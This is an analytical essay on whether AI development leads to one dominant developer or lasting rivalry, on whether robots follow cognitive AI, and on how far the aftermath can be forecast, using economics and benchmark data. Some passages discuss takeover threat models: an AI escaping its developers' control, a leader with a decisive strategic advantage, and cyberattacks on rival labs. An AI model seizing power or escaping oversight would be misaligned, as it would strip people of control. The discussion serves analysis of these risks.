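# Competing AI models, then robots, then what? Staged scenarios of AI transformation and how far they can be forecast

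## The claimed sequence and the terms it needs

In a staged scenario of AI transformation, artificial intelligence changes the world in a particular order. One such scenario has three stages. First, many developers field rival AI models of similar strength. AI then moves into robots, vehicles and factories and takes up physical production. The third stage is hard to describe, even for the people who expect it. How much of this scenario a government believes affects what it prepares for, since a dozen strong AI developers would pose different problems than one.

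People usually tell the scenario as a single story, but it contains three separate claims:

1. The rivalry claim: many developers hold models of similar strength, and this lasts.
2. The order claim: AI transforms cognitive work first (programming, writing, analysis, research) and physical work later, through robots.
3. The forecasting claim: nobody can forecast at all well what follows the robot stage.

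Any of these claims can be wrong while the others hold. A single company might pull far ahead and still release robots on the expected schedule, in which case only the rivalry claim would be wrong. A dozen companies might stay evenly matched for decades while robots remain clumsy and expensive, in which case the order claim would fail because its second stage never happened. The world after the robots might also be fairly predictable, for instance if output grew until it hit limits on land and energy that economists can already estimate.

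The rivalry claim also combines a checkable fact, that several developers are level today, with a prediction that they will stay level. Much of the disagreement is about the prediction.

### Who puts forward which part

The investor Balaji Srinivasan makes the rivalry claim most bluntly. In *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, he observes that many models from many camps have converged on similar capabilities, and he expects a balance of power to follow. He does not describe a robot stage. His closest remark is that killer AI already exists in the form of drones, which if anything suggests that part of the physical stage is already here.

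Beren Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, uses the same pair of religious labels for a future with one AI in control and a future with many of roughly equal power. Millidge, who blogs under his first name, leans weakly against the very fast self-improvement that would produce a single winner. He has no robot stage either. He does share some of the doubt about the far end of the story: in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) he admits that for a world of many AIs "we kind of have no real clue what's going on". His doubt attaches to the number of AIs, though, and has nothing to do with robots. He finds the one-AI world easier to reason about, since everything there depends on what the one AI values. If he is right, the claims interact: a failure of the rivalry claim would take away one reason for believing the forecasting claim. (Only one reason, because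 knowing that a single AI will decide everything does not tell anyone what it will decide.)

In *Two AI futures to choose from*, the technologist Ramez Naam similarly contrasts a "Singleton" future with a "Plural" one, as two visions of how a world with powerful AI might be safe. But he is arguing about which future to want, and that argument can be sound even if the other future is more likely.

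The industry's version of the order claim comes from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. In his speech at Nvidia's 2025 GTC conference, printed in Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, he described AI as a series of waves:

- Perception AI, about a decade ago: computer vision and speech recognition.
- Generative AI, the focus of the five years before the speech: systems that turn one kind of data into another, such as text into images or amino acids into proteins.
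- Agentic AI, a breakthrough of the last two or three years: systems that take in a situation, reason about a problem, plan, and then act with tools such as websites.
- Physical AI, the next wave: systems that grasp friction, inertia, and cause and effect, and that an object out of sight still exists. This is what Huang expects to make robotics possible.

Huang added that every wave has to solve three problems: finding data to learn from, training without a human in the loop, and finding a method that keeps improving with more computing power. He explained that developers solved the training problem for reasoning by using mathematics and puzzles, which have known solutions, so a model can attempt millions of examples and a computer can mark them. He did not derive the order of the waves from these problems, but the training problem could explain why robots come after reasoning, since a robot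 folding a shirt has no answer key and cannot quickly make millions of attempts. Nvidia's own remedy is Cosmos, a model that generates artificial training data for cars and robots, according to Seipel (2025) in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI agents are 'a multi-trillion-dollar opportunity'*.

Huang's list of waves varies from speech to speech. At the CES trade show in January 2025, he went from perception to generative to physical AI, according to NVIDIA (2025). Seipel reports that he used the same speech to declare the age of agents. At the Computex show later that year, he added a further phase, general robotics, after physical AI, according to NVIDIA. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he announced that the physical wave had reached its "ChatGPT moment". Yet in June 2026 his theme was again the "age of agents", according to SiliconANGLE's *Five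 thoughts from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's GTC Taipei 2026 keynote* (2026). The waves overlap, so Huang is at most giving the order in which they begin, and a claim that loose is very hard to refute. The claim worth testing is the stronger one, that AI *transforms* physical work later than cognitive work.

Nvidia supplies chips for every one of these waves, so Huang has a commercial interest in promoting them. He told the 2025 audience that each wave "opens up new market opportunities for all of us". According to Seipel, he valued agents at several trillion dollars and predicted that self-driving vehicles will be the first robotics industry of that size. This interest is a good reason to discount any claim of his that the next wave has arrived, but a weaker reason to discount the order, because Nvidia would earn money in any order. The waves also imply nothing about who wins. In his 2026 keynote,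 transcribed in NVIDIA (2026), Huang boasted that his company is in every cloud, so he has little need to favour any one customer.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's head Sam Altman (2025) dates the stages, with less confidence for each later year. He wrote that 2025 had seen agents that do real cognitive work, that 2026 "will likely" bring systems that find novel insights, and that 2027 "may" bring robots that do tasks in the real world. He then imagines people making the first million humanoid robots by conventional means, after which the robots run the whole supply chain and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar call the resulting rapid growth of physical output an industrial explosion. Altman finds it "hard to even imagine" what people will have discovered by 2035.

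So Altman accepts the order claim and something like the forecasting claim. In the same essay, he writes that most of the path ahead is now lit, and that progress is one smooth curve, though it always looks vertical to anyone looking forward. He seems fairly sure about the direction but unsure which discoveries will come. On rivalry, he recommends making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country, which suggests he doesn't think this outcome is inevitable.

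The full three-part sequence therefore combines claims from several people, none of whom argues for all three. The rivalry comes from Srinivasan and the order from Huang and Altman, while Altman and Millidge raise different doubts about how the sequence ends. Srinivasan's confidence about rivalry is not evidence for when robots will arrive, nor does Huang's confidence about robots support the claim of a balance of power.

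### The basic terms

Arguments about the rivalry claim draw on two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or even a moral code that everybody followed and enforced.

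Bostrom adds that a singleton may contain an enormous variety of independent agents, as a liberal democracy does, so a world with a thousand competing AI companies under one effective world government would still be a singleton. He thought it more likely than not that Earth would "eventually" have a singleton, which could prove correct even if rival developers remain evenly matched for a century first.

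A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else if it chooses. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, her notes on a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, quotes him describing it as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that it depends on circumstances, since a technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than threatening to destroy it, because the holder has to be safe from attack afterwards.

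A decisive advantage would let its holder form a singleton, but the holder might not use it that way. Readers of Grace's notes disagreed about whether the United States had such an advantage in the first year of the atomic bomb. One thought that America could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities at once, and was thankful that it had not. Another doubted that the advantage was decisive, since the Soviet Union had just survived losing a large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany. If people still disagree about this case decades later, they will probably also disagree during an AI race about whether anyone has a decisive advantage.

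The *lead* is how far ahead the front-runner in the race is, in months unless stated otherwise. On a *winner-take-all path*, one developer, company or state ends up far ahead of all others and stays there. Under *sustained diversity*, several independent developers or states keep roughly comparable AI power for a long time.

In the *software feedback loop*, AI systems improve AI software, which produces better AI systems that improve the software further. It is the main way a small lead might become a huge one. *Generation time* is the time one trip round the loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper published by the research organisation Forethought, treats it as the key quantity. In 2025 Altman called the use of AI tools in AI research a "larval version" of self-improvement. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026)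 reported that by August 2026 laboratories and investors were increasingly planning around the possibility that the loop was beginning to close. Lilian Weng, for example, had left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead work on the loop at OpenAI. Because the loop needs no robots, a fast one could end the rivalry before the robot stage had properly begun.

*Embodied AI* is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot or other machine. Huang's "physical AI" means nearly the same thing. The category includes more than humanoid robots. Axios' account of his January 2026 speech includes self-driving cars and Caterpillar's construction equipment.

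An *open-weight model* is a model whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot take back copies that people already have, whereas the developer of an ordinary commercial model can cut off a customer. Srinivasan cites the supply of good open models as one reason he thinks AI decentralises power.

### What "one winner" and "diversity" can mean

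Writers who predict "one winner" may mean any of three things. A developer could have the best model, judged by test results, perhaps only until a rival's next release. It could have most of the market, measured by revenue or use. Or a developer, or a state behind it, could have political or military dominance, meaning that it can make others do as it wishes.

The company with the best model may not lead the market, because it can restrict that model to a few customers while a competitor sells a slightly worse one to everybody else. Market leadership is also far short of dominance. Millidge argues that in a world of many AIs, a developer that trails by a few months mostly risks losing some market share, which he calls "unfortunate but not truly existential". To become dominant, the developer of the best model has to turn its technical superiority into power over other people before they respond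 or catch up.

It also matters who is supposed to win. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* divides the usual one-winner scenarios into those where AI laboratories work closely with a government or are nationalised by it, and those where an AI escapes everyone's control and its developer loses too.

"Diversity" is equally ambiguous. It can mean many companies, which is roughly what Srinivasan means, or models with different strengths. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) expect deep scientific breakthroughs to come more from groups of AI agents that approach a problem differently and work together than from one superintelligent agent. A single company could build and own every agent in such a group, so this differs from the rivalry claim, although the title sounds similar.

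It can also mean many copies of one model. Millidge's many-AI futures range from an oligopoly of a few distinct AIs to a "fully diluted" world of almost infinitely many, but even a very large population may have few designers. Who controls the copies still affects the distribution of power. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI together could outdo the rest of humanity and yet hold no decisive strategic advantage, because different parties control different copies.

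Suppose four cloud companies each make a quarter of all AI sales, and all rent out the same developer's model. Economists often measure concentration by an effective number, which is one divided by the sum of the squared market shares. This number is 1 / (4 × 0.25²) = 4 for the sellers and 1 / 1² = 1 for the developers. Customers can choose among four suppliers and negotiate on price, but a flaw in the model reaches all of them. The example is simplified but plausible, since Huang's 2026 keynote describes security technology that lets OpenAI's and Anthropic's models run on other companies' clouds. Sustained diversity, as defined above, requires independent developers or states, so four sellers of one model do not count.

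### Which evidence bears on which claim

Benchmark results (scores on standard tests) and market shares bear on the rivalry claim because they can show how closely matched the developers are now and, over several years, whether the gap between them is growing. Nobody has a measure of dominance, so assessing it depends on theory about how leads grow and on political signs, such as a government taking over a laboratory. Predicting whether parity will last also depends partly on theory, because a fast software feedback loop could break a pattern that had held for years.

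Robot trials and deployment figures help test the claim about the order of the stages. Trials show whether a machine can do a task under test conditions, while deployment figures show how many machines are in use for real work and are usually less impressive. Growth models, which economists use to work out what happens to output once machines can make machines, can help estimate how fast a robot stage would proceed, but not whether it has started.

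The forecasting claim is about forecasters, so the evidence for it must show how widely experts disagree and how their earlier predictions and written scenarios turned out. One correct or incorrect prediction proves little. A good record of predicting next year's benchmark scores is also weak evidence of skill at forecasting a world full of robots, because no forecast about that world has reached its target date.

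## Theory: when a lead grows and when rivals catch up

Whether today's close race stays close depends on whether a small lead keeps growing until nobody can catch the front-runner, or shrinks as others copy the front-runner's work. People were debating this question before most of today's AI companies were founded.

### The case for one winner

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the standard version. It models the speed at which an AI improves as the effort and skill that go into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). Once the AI does most of the improving itself, each gain increases optimization power, so progress speeds up unless further gains get harder at least as quickly.

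He then compared the length of this takeoff with the leads in earlier technology races, such as the one for the atomic bomb, where the runner-up tended to trail by a few months to a few years. A takeoff of a few days would almost certainly be over before the next project began its own, whereas one of several decades would give many projects time to go through it together. The outcome is harder to predict for a takeoff of months or a few years, because that is about as long as the typical lead.

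Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI as a danger to humanity, argued for a very fast takeoff in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Among his comparisons was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. For most of the construction, the chain reaction kept dying out. Then the team added one more layer, much like the others, and the reaction grew because each neutron now led to about 1.0006 further neutrons on average. Yudkowsky thought that self-improving AI could pass a similar threshold after an equally ordinary step. If so, developers could look evenly matched until one of them passed it.

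Daniel Kokotajlo tried to defend Bostrom's conclusion without assuming a very short takeoff. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued that a lead of a given number of months is worth more when progress is faster. If AI makes research ten times as fast, a developer three months ahead has technology that would have taken its rivals two and a half years to reach at the old pace.

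This only works if the lead in calendar time doesn't shrink as AI progress speeds up. It might well shrink, because faster research also helps those who are catching up. But some knowledge leaks slowly through people, as when an engineer changes jobs or a spy steals a document, and those leaks don't become ten times faster just because AI progress does.

### The case for many

Hanson doubted that the growth would happen in one place, not that it could be fast. He has himself suggested that machine intelligence could cut the doubling time of the world economy to weeks or months. In his view, innovation mostly consists of many small steps by many organisations, and a mind is useful largely because it knows many particular things. To outgrow everyone else, a single project would have to find improvements faster than the rest of the world combined, without sharing them, whereas firms usually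 do better by specialising and trading.

The history of language models since then favours Hanson on one point. The models became capable by training on an enormous amount of human text, and several companies built capable models within a short time of each other. Yudkowsky can reply that people were still doing the research during those years, so the mechanism he described had not started.

Millidge adds two reasons why even a real lead might not produce a singleton. First, turning intelligence into power takes time. A cyberattack that sabotages rival laboratories could be quick, but winning elections or buying up all the world's computing power takes longer than a lead of a few months. Second, rivals can band together. He compares this to multiplayer strategy games, where the strongest player could beat any other player alone, and the others know it and form an alliance. That seems right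 as long as the rivals notice in time and the leader can't beat all of them at once.

### One lead under three growth laws

Millidge argues that a self-improving AI can pull decisively ahead only if it doubles its capability in much less time than its lead over the nearest competitor.

Some arithmetic shows why. Take two developers on the same growth law, with one three months behind, so that the rival has today what the leader had three months ago. Capability has no agreed unit, so let it stand for the amount of useful research each developer's AI can do in a day. If growth is exponential, the leader's capability divided by the rival's is

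2^(lead / doubling time).

If capability doubles every four months, a developer with a three-month lead is 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the ratio is 2³, or 8. A thousandfold advantage would require about ten doublings in three months, or one every nine days. As long as the lead stays at three months and the doubling time doesn't change, the ratio stays the same, however capable both developers become.

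Under faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. For example, a leader's capability after t months might be 24 / (24 − t). This formula goes to infinity at month 24, so something outside it must stop the growth before then. A rival three months behind has capability 24 / (27 − t), and the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's grows without limit as month 24 approaches.

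With diminishing returns, the ratio of the leader's capability to a rival's shrinks over time. If each one's capability grows with the square of the time since it started, and the rival starts 3 units of time after the leader, the ratio is (t / (t − 3))², where t is the time since the leader started. This falls towards 1 as t increases.

| Growth law | Ratio at month 12 | Month 21 | Month 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
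| Exponential, doubling every four months | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Faster than exponential | 1.25 | 2 | 4 |
| Diminishing returns | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

At month 12, the race in which the lead is about to widen sharply is the closest of the three. An observer can therefore infer little about the growth law from a snapshot of who is ahead.

Kokotajlo's argument also fits here. Suppose the doubling time drops from four months to one when a developer's AI reaches a certain level. If the leader reaches that level three months before its rival, it doubles three times while the rival is still on the old schedule. The ratio between them rises from 1.7 to 8, then stays there once the rival reaches the same level. An eightfold advantage is large, but whether it would be decisive depends on how easily the rival could defend against it.

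Millidge is inclined to doubt a doubling time that short. Training a successor model commonly takes three to six months, so a developer with a three-month lead completes at most one generation before its rival reaches the leader's starting point. He also notes that training inputs must grow by a constant multiple for each fixed gain in performance, which looks like diminishing returns. But he acknowledges that future AIs may learn new skills without full retraining, and the software around a model can already change much faster than the model itself.

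### What copying does to a lead

The calculation so far assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. In practice, rivals read published papers, study the leader's products and hire its staff.

Suppose that, without copying, the leader would gain 2 points a month on its rival on some capability score, and that the rival closes 40% of the existing gap each month by copying. The gap settles where the two effects cancel, at 2 / 0.4 = 5 points, whatever its starting size. A gap of zero grows to 2 points after a month, then 3.2, then 3.9, while a gap of 20 falls to 14, then 10.4, then 8.2. If copying closed only 10% of the gap each month, the gap would settle at 20 points.

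Here the leader's advantage is a fixed 2 points a month. Under the one-winner argument, it should grow with the lead, because a better AI does better research. If the leader also gains 30% of the current gap every month, copying still outpaces that extra gain by 10% of the gap, so the gap settles at 2 / 0.1 = 20 points. If the extra gain is 40% or more, the gap never settles. Both camps are right about their own mechanism, and the outcome depends on whether the leader's extra gain or copying has the higher rate.

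There are decent reasons to expect copying to continue. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, an analysis by the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) observes that once a capability has been demonstrated, it tends to get cheaper to reproduce as chips improve, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. The Harvard economist Jason Furman, interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), expects the United States and China to keep copying each other.

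However, a developer can slow copying by keeping its best model for internal use, which gives rivals less to study. It would have the most reason to do this once the model had become good at AI research.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate the strength of the software feedback loop. Its central variable is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method reaches the same capability with half the training compute.

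Two loops run through this variable. Past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. They also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. The strength of each loop is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Along a chain of effects the elasticities multiply, and separate loops add up. So the total is

(effect of efficiency on new discoveries) + (effect of AI capability on new discoveries × effect of efficiency on AI capability).

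If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of researchers and chips. At 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, efficiency still rises but at a falling rate. These are the three growth laws in the table above. Economists find that in industries from farming to semiconductors, the effect of past discoveries alone is well below 1, so any acceleration would have to come from the AI.

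To put numbers in, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three terms that must exceed 1:

- The return to research. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this to 1.
- The extra research effort that comes from one more unit of AI capability. Hardly anyone has measured this.
- The response of capability to efficiency, about 6.5 when capability is on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

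The missing term must therefore be at least 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. A model that scores one ECI point higher would have to make its developer's research at least about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when there was no convincing evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point if spread evenly over the 16 points. Cunningham's team thinks the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

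That conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. They list one estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold a year, instead of threefold, when all stages of development are counted. Putting this into their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9%. The 9% also assumes that the fourfold gain was spread evenly over the 16 points. If it had all come during the last 8, it would be about 17% per point. But a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain works out at about 4% per point. A fair reading is that the threshold has probably not been reached yet, but nobody knows how far away it is.

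Crossing the threshold need not start a permanent acceleration either, because the parts of the loop that AI can't improve can limit it. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. A leader that makes this process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute it needs from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold advantage over a rival that hasn't started. If the leader later reaches a hundredfold improvement and the rival a tenfold one, the leader is still ten times as efficient at that process, but the two now need 50.5 and 55 units in total, an advantage of 9%. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts. Shortages of experimental compute, good data or human judgement could end one in much the same way.

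They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help optimise algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A developer could get far ahead in narrow capabilities and gain little market or political power, at least for a while. But they warn that small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power if the loop takes off.

One of their loops needs no automated research. Better models bring a company more revenue, which buys more chips and data, which make better models. They say this is self-evidently happening already. This loop affects the lead because recent growth has been expensive. Staff and computing power at the leading laboratories have each roughly tripled every year. With the software loop below the threshold, a developer that stopped expanding would slow down while its better-funded rivals carried on, so keeping up depends partly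 on money.

### How many developers can the market pay for?

Vipra and Korinek (2023) examined this question in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, in the first year after ChatGPT's release. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others adapt to their own uses. Anton Korinek returned to the question in INET's *Neural Network Effects*, an article about a later paper with Jai Vipra. He starts from the fact that training a model is very expensive (hundreds of millions of dollars at the time), while using it is fairly cheap. The same model can also serve copyeditors, programmers and hospitals. These costs push towards a *natural monopoly*, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two.

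The number of AI developers a market can support depends on its size as well as on their fixed costs. Suppose each developer must spend $2 billion to train each model generation, and customers together pay $10 billion more than it costs to run the models. Five equal developers can then break even. If the training cost quadruples while the surplus doubles, only two can. If the surplus also quadruples, all five can still break even.

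Korinek describes fierce competition among AI developers. In October 2024, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, and some observers thought the leading laboratories were barely covering their running costs. He compares this to textbook price competition, in which firms undercut one another until the price equals the cost of serving one more customer. At that price, no developer earns back its training costs. A price war among many developers is therefore good evidence of current rivalry but poor evidence that the rivalry will last, because someone has to keep funding the unrecovered costs.

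University of Maryland's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all been growing, each with its own strategy, because the market is expanding. The researchers warn that this coexistence may fade as growth slows and capital gets tighter. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) describes a crash in which dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

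Korinek lists several forces that could push the market towards monopoly or oligopoly even without a bust. More users generate more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. People get used to one system and don't want to learn another. And through the software feedback loop, a developer with better AI can use it to build the next generation.

Furman is less worried about tipping. Facebook's users had to be where their friends were, whereas one person can use Claude while a colleague uses ChatGPT, and Furman thinks switching between them is still relatively easy. He calls the winner-take-most assumption "an open question". MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* raises the possibility that switching costs more than it seems to, because trying out new models is expensive and companies build their applications around a particular one. Switching may therefore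 be harder for companies than for individuals.

### Why customers might spread out, or get stuck

A RAND working paper of April 2026, *Multi-Ecosystem Competition in Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Diffusion*, argues from the customers' perspective that there will be several lasting winners. *The AI market is unlikely to settle into a simple winner-take-all outcome*, a post on Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, describes the paper's argument, but ChatGPT wrote the post, so the details may be unreliable.

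The paper reportedly builds on the Bass model, a standard description of how new products spread. In its basic form, the share of the population that adopts in each period is

(p + q × F) × (1 − F).

F is the share that has already adopted, p is the strength of outside influences such as advertising, and q is the influence of existing users. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up as users persuade others, and slows again when few people are left to persuade. RAND's researchers are said to have added several competing ecosystems and let users switch between them. The choice depends on "relative net value", which is what a system is worth to a particular user, minus its cost, compared with the alternatives.

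Because users want different things, an expensive frontier model, a cheap one and a specialised one can all keep growing. Early entrants benefit from habit and integration, but these only delay users' move to something sufficiently better. This is plausible if products differ in kind, but less reassuring if one developer's AI becomes better at everything, including price, and an adoption model has no obvious way to rule that out. Even according to the post, power may still concentrate within each segment.

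Switching costs are also partly a result of what developers choose to do. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, a paper they revised in November 2026, model an established developer, a company that builds an application on its model, and a rival developer that arrives later. While using the established model, the application company learns its quirks, which makes it cheaper to stay. If the developer is more open about its model and tools, adapting the model gets cheaper now, but so does adapting the rival's model later. The developer's best strategy depends on how strong the learning is:

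- Weak learning: be fully open, charge a high fee, and take the money before the customer leaves. They call this Harvest.
- Moderate learning: keep the high fee but restrict openness, so that leaving is harder (Defend).
- Strong learning: charge a low fee and open up again, though only partly, because the customer's own experience now does most of the work of keeping it (Dominate).

So a fairly open developer may have either given up on keeping its customers or locked them in so well that it loses little by being open. Openness is therefore not a reliable sign of healthy competition. Xu and colleagues also find that forcing full openness can reduce adoption, because a developer that can no longer hold its customers stops charging the low fee. This problem can disappear if the application company can carry its experience over to another model.

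The paper holds the quality of the underlying models fixed, so it can't show whether one developer will pull ahead technically. But it does suggest that developers partly set the copying rate in the earlier example. Meta, for instance, released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then launched Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights.

### Are models already a commodity?

Grogan argues in a March 2026 preprint, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, that this contest is already over. He claims that open models have reached frontier performance, that training large models gives no lasting protection against competitors, and that value is moving to the companies that build applications.

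Much of his evidence is about cost. By his figures, training cost about $43,000 for GPT-2, $4–5 million for GPT-3, $60–100 million for GPT-4 and around $500 million for GPT-4.5. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning for a reported training cost of under $6 million. Public reports described DeepSeek's cost-saving methods, such as using only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters at a time, so anyone could copy them. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less initial compute than GPT-4.5, relying more on later stages of training.

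He is right that a price tag doesn't keep followers out for long. The step from there to "commodity" is weaker.

R1's low cost does not refute the forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that frontier training runs would reach $5–10 billion by 2025–2026, though Grogan argues that the thousandfold difference does. The forecast was about training more advanced models, while R1 matched one that already existed, which should get cheaper. The reported cost of a training run also leaves out most of the research. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and the ratios at Chinese companies were similar. A follower can skip some of the experiments that have already failed for the leader.

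His claim that capabilities are flattening also relies on test scores that can't exceed 100%, so gains must eventually shrink even when progress is rapid. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the score on a general knowledge test called MMLU rose from about 70% to 86.4%, which he counts as a smaller gain than the generation before. But the error rate fell by more than half, from about 30% to under 14%.

A company can also protect its lead by controlling things other than the model. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that established technology companies can use their control of compute, data, models and distribution channels to stifle competitors. Grogan himself says that whatever protection remains comes from the data companies gather while serving particular customers, and an established company will have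 more of this data.

AI models could become a commodity and still come from very few sellers. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) classifies possible markets by two separate questions, whether models become interchangeable and whether entering the business takes a great deal of capital. If both are true, the result is what he calls "Brent Crude AI", in which models are as uniform as oil and only companies on the scale of Exxon can afford to produce them. He considers the market's structure unsettled as of December 2026.

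Furman offers a way to reconcile some of this. He compares frontier models to cars whose top speed rises from 300 to 500 miles an hour. Racing drivers care, but everybody else is fine with far less. Most customers may soon treat models as a commodity while a small group still needs the best. Unfortunately, his examples of that group's uses are cybersecurity, military espionage and cutting-edge research, which are the most relevant to a decisive strategic advantage. We could learn very little about those uses from commodity prices for office work.

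### From "many now" to "many later"

Srinivasan infers a future balance of power directly from the similarity of today's models. That inference needs a reason to think that whatever keeps the models similar will continue to do so.

A close race today is weak evidence that diversity will last, because people who predict a single winner also expect a close race beforehand. Millidge makes this point even though he mostly sides with those who expect many AIs to coexist. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a close race today had a 90% chance of occurring if diversity is going to last and a 70% chance if one developer is going to win. The ratio is about 1.3, so someone who began at even odds should move to about 56% for lasting diversity, which is little reason to stop worrying about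 a single winner.

The close race does help his case indirectly, because a short lead leaves fewer doublings before rivals reach the same point. With a one-month doubling time, cutting the lead from three months to one reduces the leader's advantage from eightfold to twofold. This is most reassuring if growth is steadily exponential. If growth became much faster than exponential, even a lead of a few weeks could be enough.

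Earlier technology markets don't support the inference either. Furman cites Google in search and Meta in social networking as cases where one firm came to dominate, but strong network effects drove that outcome, and AI seems to have weaker ones. These cases show that a competitive market can tip toward one firm, but not whether the AI market will.

A better argument for lasting diversity would draw on three claims from the other papers: rivals copy the leader faster than the feedback loop extends its lead, revenue keeps up with training costs, and governments or competitors act together against anyone who gets too far ahead. Each claim is plausible now but could stop being true without much warning.

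Srinivasan also expects a balance of power because AI is constrained. He says it works "middle-to-middle", meaning that people have to set the goals, write the prompts and check the results, so AI amplifies many different humans instead of replacing them. This would slow a software feedback loop, since human researchers would remain the bottleneck. But he concedes that these limits may be overcome, and AI developers are working hard to overcome them. If AI systems learn to choose and check their own research, these limits will no longer support his case for a balance of power just when a lead becomes most dangerous.

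## Market and benchmark data on rivalry between developers

Srinivasan observes that many models have reached similar strength, but whether the data support this depends on the measure. When people vote on which of two answers they prefer, many models look similarly strong, and increasingly so. On tests with right answers, two American companies were clearly ahead of most others in mid-2026. Among consumer apps, one company still had most of the daily users, though its share was falling.

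### Changes at the top

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined benchmark score that Cunningham's team used. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

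The seven-week median is calculated per model, so it does not by itself show fierce competition between companies. A company with no rivals could produce the same median by releasing a better model every seven weeks. The score table that Epoch AI published with its finding runs to June 2026 and contains seven record-setting models from August 2025 onwards: GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. Six of them are OpenAI's. Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the record for 23 days, and OpenAI held it for the rest of the time.

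OpenAI's dominance of that list is fragile too, because it depends partly on Pro versions that use extra computing power for each answer. If those versions are excluded, Anthropic takes the lead twice, for a week in April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7 and again in June with Claude Fable 5.

The gaps between records are also small compared with the error in the scores. Each of the last six records beat the previous one by between 0.5 and 3.4 points, while the uncertainty interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is 12 points wide. A single statistical fit produces all the scores, so new data about other models can change a model's score. In a table from May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 and led for two weeks. In the recalculated June table, it scores 155.1 and never led.

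The distances between companies are more informative than the number of lead changes. Epoch AI finds that the frontier of the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so dividing a gap by 14 and multiplying by 12 turns it into a rough lead in months. Here is each large developer's best model in the June 2026 table:

| Developer | Best model | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
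|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 | under 1 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 | 7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7 |
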